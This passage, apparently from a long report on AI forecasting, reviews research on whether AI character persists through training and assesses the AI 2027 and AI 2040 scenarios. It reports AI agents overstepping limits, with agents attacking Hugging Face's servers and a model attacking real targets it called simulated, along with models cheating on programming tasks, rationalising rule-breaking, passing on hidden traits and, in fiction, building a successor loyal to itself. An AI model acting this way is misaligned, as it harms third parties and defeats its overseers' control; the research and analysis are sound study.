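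### Whether AIs have characters at all

Critics object that this definition of character is so broad that it includes almost any stable pattern of AI behaviour, and hardly anyone would deny that AI behaviour matters. But MacAskill and Davidson's examples involve familiar human traits, such as honesty and loyalty. Critics think this brings in the much stronger assumption that training can give an AI such traits and that they will carry over to situations unlike any in its training.

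Some critics also doubt that a company's written description of its AI has much to do with how the AI turns out. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec and Anthropic a constitution, but both companies also train their AIs heavily on difficult tasks. These documents may help explain why one chatbot is more pleasant than another but be little help in predicting how a far more capable successor would behave. A defender can answer that the link between the document and the AI's behavior only has to be partly predictable. "Goals" is the obvious alternative to the word "character", but it suggests that an AI pursues a particular outcome in everything it does.

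Researchers can partly test whether AIs have general traits. If AIs do, a model that scores well on one test of good behaviour should tend to score well on others. Researchers at OpenAI checked this across the company's models from o3 to GPT-5.5. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.107 between tests, where 1 would mean that the tests ranked the models identically and 0 that they were unrelated. This is more than chance would produce, but it is low enough that knowing a model rarely flatters users helps only a little in predicting whether it cheats at programming.

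The same researchers also found that training can produce broader traits. They replaced 5 percent of a model's usual reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, with conversations about health in which they rewarded good behaviour. The resulting model did better than one with the usual training on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. It scored 0.40 for avoiding cheating on impossible programming tasks, compared with 0.14 for the other model. When the researchers used a similar mix of conversations but rewarded only general helpfulness, they saw no significant improvement. So "character" is a reasonable word for something real in these systems, although it is much less consistent than character in people.

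### Which use of AI comes first

How much early character matters also depends on what people use the early systems for. Forethought, the research group that published MacAskill and Davidson's paper, asks which transformative use of AI will come first, because each one changes who has power and what tools people have when the next arrives.

Forethought uses the term "silent intelligence explosion" for the path on which AI research speeds up out of public view. On that path, the first superintelligent systems are the ones whose disposition matters most, because they will handle every later problem. Few people outside one company would have any influence over that disposition.

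On the path Forethought calls "epistemics first", AI gradually becomes part of how people find information, make decisions and coordinate. Systems much weaker than later ones then have a large effect, because they determine what people see and trust. If these early systems are honest, governments could reach the dangerous stage understanding their situation far better than anyone does now, and large agreements might become feasible. If they mislead people, society could be worse at noticing the danger than it is today.

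Forethought thinks people may be able to change the order, for instance by investing in coordination tools before AI research speeds up too much. It also suspects that the silent path gets too much attention because a world like today's is easier to picture. It argues that technologies rarely advance in one great jump and that current AIs already seem close to being able to transform other areas. METR's finding that AI speeds up research at Anthropic suggests that the automation of AI research is already under way, but this could easily happen at the same time as the transformation of other areas. A forecast that gives only the date of superintelligence omits the order of these changes.

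### What each AI passes on in AI 2027

In AI 2027, each AI helps to make the next, but the training rewards matter more than the predecessor's character. Copies of Agent-2 write the training data for Agent-3 and help people supervise it, and Agent-3 then monitors Agent-4. Neither Agent-2 nor Agent-3 passes on its aims. Agent-3 ends up with a distorted version of the company's written rules, and Agent-4 ends up with whatever drives scored best in training.

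This changes when Agent-4 designs Agent-5. Agent-4 is the first AI in the story that can choose its successor's aims, although it starts with the same crude methods as its human developers. It also has a philosophical problem, because its drives conflict and it can't tell which are its real goals. It postpones the question by building Agent-5 around one aim, which Kokotajlo and colleagues give as "make the world safe for Agent-4". In the terms used earlier, $a$ and $b$ are close together until this handover and then far apart. That is why the committee's vote on Agent-4 matters much more than any earlier decision about an AI's character.

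The scenario's writers weren't confident about what goals Agent-4 would have. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) lists six things that might shape the behaviour of an AI like Agent-3. Three of the writers estimated how likely each was to be prominent. Several could be prominent at once, so the columns add up to more than 100 percent.

| What shapes the AI's behaviour | Daniel Kokotajlo | Thomas Larsen | Eli Lifland |
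|---|---|---|---|
| The company's written rules | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What the developers intended | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| A distorted version of the rules or intentions | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| A desire for reward | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Drives that happened to help in training | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else | 50% | 90% | 50% |

Kokotajlo's estimate of the chance that a desire for reward would be prominent was ten times Larsen's, but the scenario they wrote together doesn't show this disagreement. It had to depict one outcome, so they chose an AI that came to want things like knowledge and resources for their own sake because they are useful for almost any task. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalled giving that outcome perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance.

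The "something else" category includes the possibility that AIs learn how to behave from science fiction and other writing about AI. Kokotajlo called it an open question whether later training would remove this influence. Researchers have since run several experiments on the question.

### Do traits survive later training?

Companies train language models in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In later stages, called post-training, the company teaches it to act as an assistant and rewards it for good answers or completed tasks.

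Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four fairly small models from scratch, varying only the text about AI in their training data. They then tested the models on scenarios with two possible actions. In one, taken from AI 2027's account of Agent-5, the model had to choose between building a successor faithful to its developers' goals and one loyal to its own goals. On the main set of questions, a model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time. Adding stories of well-behaved AIs, which made up about 1 percent of the training text, reduced this to 9 percent. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the figures were 34 and 9 percent.

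Removing most writing about AI also lowered the original figure, from 45 to 31 percent. Forecasts of AI takeover may therefore make takeover slightly more likely by teaching models how an AI is expected to behave. But the researchers trained another model on extra stories of badly behaved AIs, and after post-training it did better than the ordinary model. They suggest that early exposure may have made the bad behaviour easier to train away. The models also only chose between two written answers, which is very different from acting over weeks.

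Other evidence suggests that traits are more durable if a model learns them early. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Ji and colleagues that further training quickly erased behaviour learned in post-training, while behaviour from pretraining was far more robust. Post-training can still make traits somewhat durable. *Open Character Training* (2025) used it to give three open models 11 different personas and found them more robust than personas created by instructions alone.

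*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reports a much less encouraging result. The researchers trained a model on 190 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of documents about dispatchers at an imaginary shipping business who follow a charter of fair-trading rules. They then trained it on 8,192 examples of choosing a ship, in all of which the charter and the pursuit of profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 164 of the examples (2 percent) changed to favour profit, the model followed the charter 13 percent of the time.

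The two versions of the model were almost indistinguishable in conversation, so anyone who judged their character by talking to them would have missed the change. Both showed knowledge of the charter and stated a preference for following rules over making money.

These results conflict less than they appear to, because Baines's examples rewarded the opposite of what the models had read and Tice's post-training didn't. A character seems to persist through training that is neutral towards it, but to change quickly when training rewards something else.

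Experiments with deliberately harmful training fit this pattern. Jagadeesh and colleagues took a model they had rewarded for good behaviour through reinforcement learning and trained it to give bad medical advice. Its medical answers became much worse, but its score on a general test of misalignment fell by only 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had no reinforcement learning. Because of that difference, the researchers can't tell whether the smaller drop came from rewarding good behaviour or whether any long reinforcement learning would have had the same effect.

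Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught an open OpenAI model a written constitution and then rewarded it for breaking some of the rules. The earlier training slowed the learning of one of the two bad behaviours they tested but prevented neither. Some good behaviour survived on tasks unlike those in the later training. Before 92 percent of its harmful answers, however, the model wrote reasoning that its rules didn't apply, compared with 34 percent for a model that had never learned the constitution. It made little difference whether the constitution gave reasons for its rules.

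So incentives seem to override the early traits they directly oppose, while other traits last longer. This supports MacAskill and Davidson's point about rare situations, since ordinary commercial training will seldom reward an AI for helping with a coup. Honesty about difficult work may be harder to preserve, because a developer who can't check the answers may reward convincing lies. But all these experiments used one model at a time, and most of the models were small.

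### Can one AI's traits pass to another through data?

AIs already write training data for other AIs, as Agent-2 does for Agent-3. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pick up another model's preferences from data that seems unrelated to those preferences, an effect they called subliminal learning.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment. They told a "teacher" model to love a particular animal or person and then asked it to continue lists of random numbers. After removing anything except correctly formatted numbers, they trained a "student" copy of the same original model on 10,000 of the lists. A second student learned from a teacher with no such instruction. They then asked both students about their favourites.

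One of the largest effects was in Qwen, a Chinese open model. The student of a teacher model that favored Donald Trump named him in about 78 percent of its answers, compared with about 0.06 percent for the comparison student. A simple classifier trained to tell a teacher's numbers from ordinary ones did barely better than chance, so a company might not detect the problem by inspecting the data.

But the effect was unreliable. Students of teachers that preferred elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the comparison student did. The Ministral model showed almost no effect. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), subliminal learning appears most consistently when teacher and student come from the same original model. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that a student may pick up a related trait instead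 of the teacher's own, so a test for the original trait alone could miss the effect.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found a more serious limit. LoRA saves computing resources by training a small add-on and leaving the original network unchanged. In their experiments with open models, subliminal learning disappeared when they retrained the whole network. It also depended on the wording around the question. In one test, the student model named the wolf in 98 percent of its answers when its opening instructions matched those used in training, but in less than 1 percent when the instructions named a different AI and company.

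A preference isn't very stable if it disappears when someone changes the opening instructions. These findings make it less likely that aims will pass unnoticed down a long series of AIs through data alone. They don't rule out the scenario in AI 2027, where Agent-4 controls the research and deliberately shapes its successor, because no teacher in these experiments was trying to influence its student.

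### What AIs in use have done

Evidence from real systems is harder to interpret, because outsiders rarely know how companies trained them. OpenAI's released models improved on Jagadeesh and colleagues' tests of good traits from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking and again to GPT-5.5 Thinking, though they remained relatively weak at accepting correction and being open about their reasoning. Good traits may have carried over from one model to the next, but it is equally possible that OpenAI got better at training each one, in which case the predecessor's character made no difference.

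Khursheed and colleagues describe two incidents in 2026 in which AI agents also broke rules they evidently knew. OpenAI agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although they noted in their reasoning that this was outside their task. A Claude model kept attacking real targets after arguing to itself that they were simulated. The researchers suggest that training which accidentally rewards rule-breaking could be one cause, and the excuses resemble those in their experiment. But they haven't shown that such training caused either incident.

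The incidents weaken the argument, made for example by Bentham's Bulldog, that the friendliness of current models suggests ordinary training may work. The shipping experiment suggests that a model that is friendly in conversation and can recite its rules may still break them during a long task. Forecasters learn more about a system's character from what it does during tasks than from what it says, particularly when breaking a rule would help it succeed.

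### How each method handles character

Of the three methods, only a story naturally follows a disposition from one AI to the next. It can show which decision gave an AI its aims and who could still have changed them. But writers have to choose one character for each AI, and Lifland thought the one in AI 2027 was probably wrong. Writers could reduce this problem by keeping the events fixed and changing only the AI's character, as MacAskill and Davidson do in their pairs. If a takeover happens with four of the six kinds of motive Kokotajlo lists, the exact choice matters less.

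A premise chain covers every character an AI might have, but reduces them to a few probabilities. In Carlsmith's argument, character appears mainly in the premises about alignment difficulty and harmful power-seeking. The AI that obeys the general in the coup story would hardly count towards his total probability, because it does what its user asks and seeks no power for itself. The chain also doesn't distinguish between a fault that the next model will lack and one that every later model will inherit. A forecaster could add a premise about this, such as "given that the first AI to automate research is misaligned, its successors are too".

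Takeoff models don't include character, but they could estimate how many generations of AI there will be between the first automated researcher and superintelligence, which the other methods need to know. If $a-b$ is 0.8, the first AI's character makes a difference of 51 percentage points after three generations, but only 11 after ten. A takeoff with a few large jumps would therefore preserve more of the early character than one with many small steps, even if both took the same number of months.

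None of the methods can supply values for $a$ and $b$. Researchers could begin to estimate them by training two series of small models that differ only in the character of the first model. Each model would write the training data for the next and grade its answers, and the researchers would measure how quickly the two series became alike.

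## Can conflict and political response be forecast?

Researchers could train two series of AIs that differ only in the character of the first one, but they can't run the same crisis under two different presidents. Governments and voters also react to forecasts. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), of the 80,000 Hours podcast, say that AI 2027 had millions of readers, including Vice President Vance. If the scenario persuades officials to slow AI down, their response will make events depart from it. But it may help cause the race it describes if it convinces them that they must beat China.

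The AI 2027 team faced this problem directly in its next scenario, AI 2040: Plan A, published in July 2026, because the plot depends on what governments choose to do.

### A story that assumes its politics

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without intervention, but a deal between the United States and China delays it until 2040. In the timeline given by *What Is AI 2040?*, a Japanese consultancy's guide (Hamamoto, 2026), Congress passes a transparency law in 2027 that changes little. By 2028 the datacentres under construction cost twice the American military budget, and AI is the biggest issue in the presidential election. In 2029 the president proposes a joint slowdown and China accepts. The economy grows by about 50 percent in 2032. In 2035 AI matches the top human experts in every field, and governments hold it at that level for five years while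 researchers work on alignment.

The two governments don't trust each other, so the deal relies on inspection. In the first year, owners of large datacentres and their suppliers declare their big purchases and sales, each country sends inspectors to the other, and all new training stops. By the end of the year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent of its AI chips. Training then resumes in monitored datacentres, where companies have to publish nearly all their research. Customers' conversations with AIs stay private.

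The deal also has to limit the danger if it collapses. Daniel Kokotajlo explained on a podcast from Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, that a collapse after several years would restart the race with far more computing power. He guesses that with 100 times as many chips, AI research would go about ten times as fast. Under the deal, both countries therefore have switches that can destroy the new datacentres. In case someone sabotages the switches, China builds its datacentres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, where the rival could easily seize them.

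The AI Futures Project recommends that America seek this deal, but presents what follows as a prediction. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that America is wise "by narrative fiat" while its rivals have to behave believably. The writers therefore had to give China reasons to accept. China shares America's fears about AI, and because it is behind, it would gain from an enforced tie.

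This distinction determines which criticisms count against the forecast. Hamamoto reports that James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute called growth of 50 percent in one year close to "science fantasy". The team has to answer that objection because it disputes a prediction. The objection that no president would act so sensibly does not count against the forecast, because the scenario never predicted that one would.

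### The odds the writers give

A conditional forecast is of limited use without an estimate of how likely its condition is. AI 2040 gives the president five main options in 2029, and a supplement to the scenario compares them. The table shows the supplement's figures as Hamamoto reports them. Eli Lifland estimated the length of takeoff and the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI, assuming the country starts each plan in early 2029. The last column gives the range of odds from five of the six authors. The supplement splits Plan C in two and gives no separate odds for Plan S, an indefinite global halt.

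| Plan | What the United States does | From automated coding to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding AI takeover | Odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees a verified slowdown with China | About 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotages China's AI programme and uses the extra time for safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Slows its own companies through regulation | 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
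| C | Leaves the leading company to spend some of its lead on safety | 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| D | Races at nearly full speed | 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

All five thought Plan D was the most likely, but Thomas Larsen, who led the project, gave it 50 percent and Lifland gave it 25. Rodriguez and Cox report a slightly higher range, 5 to 20 percent, for Plan A or anything similar.

Forecasters can't leave politics out, because in Lifland's estimates, moving ten percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A raises the overall chance of avoiding a takeover by almost five points, even if views of the technology stay the same.

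The odds also moved quickly. By 3 August, less than a month after publication, Kokotajlo had raised Plan A from 15 to 18 percent and lowered Plan D from 30 to 20, with most of the difference going to other options. Lawfare's host linked the change to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Kokotajlo was also encouraged by a petition in which 1,000 employees of AI companies asked for the government to be able to slow AI development. The revisions are reasonable, but he made them by judgement, and there is no published model that others could use to check how far an incident like the Hugging Face attack should move the odds.

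### Forecast or preference

The AI Futures Project paid Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, to criticise drafts of AI 2040, and then asked him to publish the objections it hadn't resolved. His first objection is that readers can't distinguish what the writers want from what they expect. The scenario leaves out both events the writers find implausible and events they find undesirable. In the scenario, for example, people hand control to AIs in 2040. This could be the best future the writers can imagine, the most realistic of the good ones, or the easiest to sell to policymakers.

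Ngo would prefer a much slower handover. In the story, alignment becomes a science in 2038 and people hand over power two years later, which he thinks is too soon for most of them to understand and consent to the decision. He advised the writers to remove every date after the deal. The writers could reply that nothing slower is politically feasible, but he worries that publishing that judgement would make slower plans look even less feasible.

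Alexander's account supports Ngo on the dates. He writes that the story's AIs begin an intelligence explosion soon after the handover just for "narrative flow", and that if they needed until 2100 to be sure it was safe, people should give them that long. A policymaker who reads only the title would not know this. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, describes the story as halfway between science fiction and a proposed treaty. The writers could fix much of this by labelling each event as recommended, expected, or included only because the story needed it.

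### Whether there has to be a race

Ngo's second objection concerns what causes government policy. Many security analysts start from the rivalry between states. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) expected the race between the United States and China to intensify as AGI came closer. AI 2040 also treats a race as the default without a deal.

Ngo expects leaders to be more afraid of what AI will do at home than abroad. Republicans remember being censored on social media and fear that AI will be used the same way. Democrats worry about the power of technology owners such as Elon Musk. China's leaders care greatly about stability. AI would help them with surveillance, but it could also help citizens express discontent. He points out that even at the height of the Cold War, America was absorbed in conflicts over civil rights and Vietnam, and never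 competed with the Soviet Union as hard as a united country could have. If he is right, a forecaster who treats each country as a single player will miss most of what drives its decisions.

Ngo also thinks stories about a race can help cause one, because they make restraint look naive. He compares their writers to John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, who favoured a preemptive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. In Ngo's view, von Neumann's abstract logic left out the many practical frictions that kept the superpowers from war. The comparison is a useful warning, but it is weak evidence about the odds of conflict. The Cold War happened only once, and even if the chance of war had been 30 percent, war would most likely not have happened.

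A small game shows when a forecast could fulfil itself. Suppose each government values the outcomes as follows (the numbers are invented): 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. If it thinks the other will hold back with probability $q$, holding back is the better choice when

$$4q > 3q + 2(1-q)$$

which means when $q$ is above two thirds. If both governments believe a forecast that puts restraint at 50 percent, both will race. If they believe one that puts it at 80 percent, both will hold back.

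If inspections let a government catch the other cheating early, being the only one to hold back might be worth 1 instead of 0, and the threshold would fall from two thirds to a half. This is roughly why AI 2040 puts so much emphasis on verification. But if a leader thinks winning the race alone is worth 5, racing is the better choice whatever the other side does, and an optimistic forecast won't help.

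Kokotajlo summarized Ngo's advice on Lawfare as "deny the premise" by telling leaders that it isn't really a race, because the winner will lose control of its AIs. In the game, this lowers the value of winning. Kokotajlo conceded that Ngo may be right, but said that his team writes about a race with China because "that's where D.C. is at", and that its recommendations make sense even to someone who believes in the race.

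He conceded more on domestic politics. He now regrets that nothing important happens in AI 2040 until the deal with China. He thinks a deal is more likely if America has already put a good version of the rules into force, whereas those who want to be tough on China say America can't regulate until China does the same. Another of his reasons, reported by Rodriguez and Cox, is that Chinese AI progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing American progress also slows Chinese progress. In August the team proposed several domestic measures, including minimum shares of computing power for serving customers and for safety research.

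In *Plan A*, a post published the day after the scenario, Larsen (2026) described American domestic governance as "further outside our domains of expertise" and asked others to work on it. He also wanted someone to write a version of the scenario in which domestic regulation comes first.

The two men still disagree about takeoff. Ngo thinks the team underrates his other objections because it expects superintelligence so soon, and he notes that AI has changed the world much less than people would have expected from its test scores. Kokotajlo replied that AI companies' revenue has grown faster than AI 2027 predicted, and that speeding up AI research is itself a large effect. If takeoff is as slow as Ngo expects, domestic politics will have many more years to shape it.

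A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post suggested another political response, in which the government simply takes over the AI companies. The commenter argued that voters dislike these companies and that the candidate with the simplest solution tends to win. In Plan B, the leading companies merge into one project under the president, but they do so to beat China. A takeover driven by public anger at home could have quite different results.

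### What tabletop exercises add

In a tabletop exercise, someone playing the Chinese leader may see an obvious move that two scenario writers would miss, and has no reason to keep to a planned plot. In one of the AI 2027 team's 25 or so games, for example, a player suggested a lie detector, which led to a coup. The game exposed a real danger in a tool that had looked purely helpful.

Such games are weak evidence about what governments will do. The players have hours instead of months, and they don't have to face voters, generals or a hostile party. They may also take more risks than a real president, because nobody dies if they are wrong. The organisers decide how capable the AIs are and what information each player gets, so their assumptions affect every game. Even 25 realistic, independent games would be too few to tell us much about rare events. An outcome with an 11 percent chance of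 occurring in each game would be absent from all 25 about 5 percent of the time.

Kokotajlo's favourite precedent shows both the value and the limits of these exercises. On Lawfare he described how the Japanese navy rehearsed its attack on Midway in 1942. In one game, the officer playing the Americans had a fleet waiting to the north, which wrecked the Japanese force. The planners dismissed this result because they wrongly believed the Americans didn't know they were coming. The real battle went much like the game. The game had revealed the danger but not how likely it was, which depended on what the Americans knew.

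Kokotajlo would like American officials to test their AI plans in the same way, with someone assigned to make them fail. This is a good use of a game, because a fatal flaw in a plan needs fixing even if nobody knows how likely the enemy is to find it.

### Where trend lines stop

Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that the best-known AI forecasters earned their reputation when the future of AI was mostly a technical question. They had "alpha", an investor's word for an edge over the market, because they took steady exponential trends seriously when others found the results absurd. But the course of AI now increasingly depends on questions like who shapes President Trump's views, whether job losses cause a populist backlash, and whether tension over Taiwan cuts off the supply of chips. Nobody can answer those questions by extrapolating trends, and Nardo notes that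 the same forecasters' political predictions have mostly done worse than their technical ones.

Nardo also complains that the AI Futures Project treats political response as exogenous, meaning that the modeller sets it and the model doesn't calculate it. This is true of the team's takeoff model. AI 2040 at least gives odds for each plan, but those odds aren't connected to the model. The team has no equation for how a sudden acceleration might frighten voters into demanding a slowdown, which would then change the acceleration.

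Some technical questions are hard to forecast too. AI 2040 shows little disagreement about the politics of Plan B, to which it gives 8 to 15 percent, but far more about whether misaligned AI would take over under Plan C. Hamamoto reports that Larsen and Kokotajlo put the chance of a takeover at roughly 70 percent, while their co-author Ryan Greenblatt puts it at about 20 percent. Trends are a good guide to test scores and computing power, but alignment has no comparable trend line.

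Some political outcomes can be forecast. Forecasters in Tetlock's tournaments did well on political questions that resolved within about a year. Trends in AI development can also help. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that even if growth slows, AI companies may be spending more than the US military budget on datacentres by 2028, and that this is part of why he expects AI to be a major election issue. The spending trend supports a forecast that politicians will argue about AI, but it doesn't indicate which party will want to restrain the companies or what that party will propose.

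For example, someone could have foreseen ChatGPT from technical trends and still misjudged how the public would respond. Alexander (2026) recalls in *Against SURA* that until about 2023, people who worked on AI safety thought a global pause was very unlikely and prepared for a world without one. After ChatGPT alerted the public to AI, the same people decided that a pause was more likely than they had thought.

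For questions about longer periods, forecasters can look at how often similar things have happened. The deal in AI 2040 has to last about 11 years. If the chance of collapse is 2 percent a year, the deal has an 80 percent chance of lasting that long. At 5 percent a year this falls to 57 percent, and at 10 percent a year to 31 percent. Alexander mentions two precedents in his introduction to Plan A, and they imply very different rates. The START nuclear treaties lasted for decades before tensions over Ukraine led to their suspension, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

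Kokotajlo doubts that nuclear treaties are the right comparison, because a country's own AIs might turn on it, which its missiles are extremely unlikely to do. He told Rodriguez that a better model is the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, in which former enemies coordinated every day while spying on each other. The alliance shows that rivals can cooperate closely against a shared danger, but both could see the enemy they were fighting, and many officials don't yet believe in the danger from AI.

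### The talks of autumn 2026

The first real evidence on American and Chinese intentions came soon after AI 2040 was published. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. In November, Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, AI should always stay under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this.

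The AI 2040 story was right that the two governments might find a shared interest in controlling AI, and its reasons for China's interest still look plausible. But nothing important happens in the story until 2029, whereas the governments started talking in 2026. The talks also began without the features that make the story's deal work, such as inspections and a pause in training. A supporter of AI 2040 can treat the talks as an early step towards Plan A, but Ngo can argue that they are a sign that both governments were already more cautious than the race story suggests.

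Step-by-step reasoning has a different problem. Suppose a forecaster gave Plan A a 15 percent chance before the talks. If such talks are 90 percent likely in worlds that lead to Plan A and 50 percent likely in other worlds, the estimate should rise to 24 percent. If they are 80 percent likely in the other worlds, because rivals often hold friendly talks that lead nowhere, it should rise only to about 17 percent. The published odds were for whole plans, so anyone using them has to choose the likelihood of talks in each case after seeing the result.

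Forecasters could avoid this next time by picking a more demanding event from the story and estimating its chances in advance. In the AI 2040 deal, both countries first have the owners of large datacentres declare their chip purchases. Governments can hold a summit without committing to much, but they are much less likely to reveal where their chips are unless they are seriously considering a deal.

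## Which method has the better record

Daniel Kokotajlo's two scenarios have described AI technology more accurately than most surveys and forecasting panels, but they have been much less accurate about politics and society. This is a good record for one writer. It doesn't show that scenarios work better than step-by-step reasoning, because many of the numbers in his scenarios came from trend lines and models.

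A fair test needs forecasts with dates and definitions, so that nobody can change their meaning afterwards. It also needs a baseline, such as a trend line, because a correct forecast shows little skill if everyone expected the result. Scenario writers and step-by-step reasoners should answer the same questions at the same time, and someone else should grade the answers. None of the best-known evaluations meets all these conditions.

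Even careful forecasters can leave out definitions. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) describes how the investor Nathan Benaich grades the predictions in his annual State of AI Report. When a prediction has several conditions, he grades it on all of them. He counted two of last year's ten predictions as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. But the last prediction in his October 2026 report is "AGI 2027", with no definition of AGI, so he may struggle to grade it a year later.

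Anyone grading a scenario first has to decide which parts of it count as claims. Eli Lifland said on the AXRP podcast that the AI 2027 team chose what they thought most likely on the large questions, such as timing, misalignment and government involvement, then filled in details they knew were individually unlikely. A grader will therefore find many misses by counting every detail, or many hits by looking for resemblances.

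FutureSearch, a group of outside forecasters who had contributed to the scenario's timelines, acknowledges in its *AI 2027 Update* (2026) that it can't measure how accurate a story is. In the scenario, for example, "AI safety sympathizers" lose their jobs or influence in May 2027. In February 2026, the US defence secretary designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused the Pentagon's terms. FutureSearch treats this as a parallel because in both cases a commitment to safety came to look like disloyalty, but a government punishing a company differs from people losing influence inside one.

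### The 2021 essay

*What 2026 Looks Like* has had more time to be proved right or wrong than any other detailed AI scenario. *Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025) graded 35 of the scenario's claims about 2022 to 2024.

| Year described | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

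The share of correct claims fell from 78 percent for 2022 to 44 percent for 2024, as one would expect when each year of a story builds on the last. The evaluator rated all the wrong claims as at least speculative when Kokotajlo made them. One of the essay's best predictions was that the largest training run in 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations. A commenter pointed out that xAI had trained Grok-2 that year with about 3 × 10²⁵.

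The evaluator spent about an hour on the grading, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several grades after showing them to Lifland, who worked with Kokotajlo, so the grading was not wholly independent. The only baseline was the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose predictions had scored much worse on the same scale. But Asimov was predicting an average of 36 years ahead, so Kokotajlo's better score is weak evidence of how he compares with other AI forecasters of 2021.

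Graders can also judge the same claim differently. The evaluator was impressed by the essay's claim that nobody would train substantially bigger models in 2024. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, raised it with Kokotajlo as a miss, because companies trained some bigger models that year.

The errors are easier to understand by subject. The table combines the main hits and misses that Kokotajlo and Collier discussed.

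| Subject | What the essay got right | What it got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI technology | Models would write notes to themselves while reasoning, then work as agents; useful assistants would arrive in 2026 | Companies would build agents by training language models on games |
| Business | By 2023, revenue would cover the cost of training | New factories would ease the chip shortage in 2024 |
| Politics and society | The United States would restrict chip exports to China, though this came in 2022 instead of 2024 | AI propaganda would surge, and the internet would split into ideological camps with their own technology |

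Kokotajlo told Collier that he had "basically missed" on propaganda. In 2021 many technology companies seemed to be using moderation to favour the left, and he expected they would use AI for this too, until conservatives built their own internet. Instead, taking sides in this way became unfashionable, and some of the companies ended up supporting Donald Trump. He also thinks he was probably wrong about AI persuasion, although he notes that a company subtly influencing its users would try to hide it.

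Kokotajlo's technical misses were less serious, because he was often right about what would happen but wrong about how. AI agents arrived in 2025, as he predicted, but companies trained them on programming, mathematics and web research rather than video games. He hadn't worked out how expensive it would be for a language model to process video games, or how little extra revenue this would bring.

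He was sometimes too cautious. He expected hundreds of millions of people to talk to chatbots regularly by 2026, and he now puts the number in the billions. The evaluator also thought the essay underestimated AI capabilities overall.

### AI 2027 so far

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that the goal of AI 2027 was "predictive accuracy", and they included many numbers that people could check. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's numbers for 2025 with what had happened (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). They estimated the pace of each measure as a percentage of its pace in the scenario, and put the overall figure at about 65 percent. In July they added that newer data suggested about 75 percent.

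| Measure | In AI 2027 | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| METR's 80 percent time horizon | On schedule = 100% | 104% or 66% |

The last row has two results because AI 2027 made two different predictions. Time horizons kept up with a typical run of the team's model in which superhuman coders arrive in March 2027, but they fell well behind the curve on the team's chart. The blogger titotal had shown that this curve didn't match the model.

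Two gradings of the SWE-bench prediction disagree, probably because they used results from different ways of running the test. In the team's grading, the prediction looks like a clear miss, since the best score started at 72 percent and rose by 2.5 points instead of 13, to the 74.5 percent scored by Claude Opus 4.1. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) called the same prediction remarkably close. It listed Opus 4.1 at 80 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 82 percent at the end of September.

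The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category, which gave between 58 and 66 percent. Across individual predictions, the mean would have been 75 percent and the median 84 percent. These figures are higher mainly because nearly half of the predictions concerned computing power, where progress was close to schedule.

The newsletter Second Thoughts called even 65 percent too generous. It objected that the figure mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and datacentre construction, while AI's speedup of AI research, which drives the story, was growing at only 17 percent of the predicted pace. Lifland and colleagues explained in August that this was partly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the story began. The story had started from too high a figure, so the actual speedup had to reach that figure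 before any progress showed on this measure.

By August the team put the overall pace at 70 to 90 percent. Some of the improvement may come from dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench.

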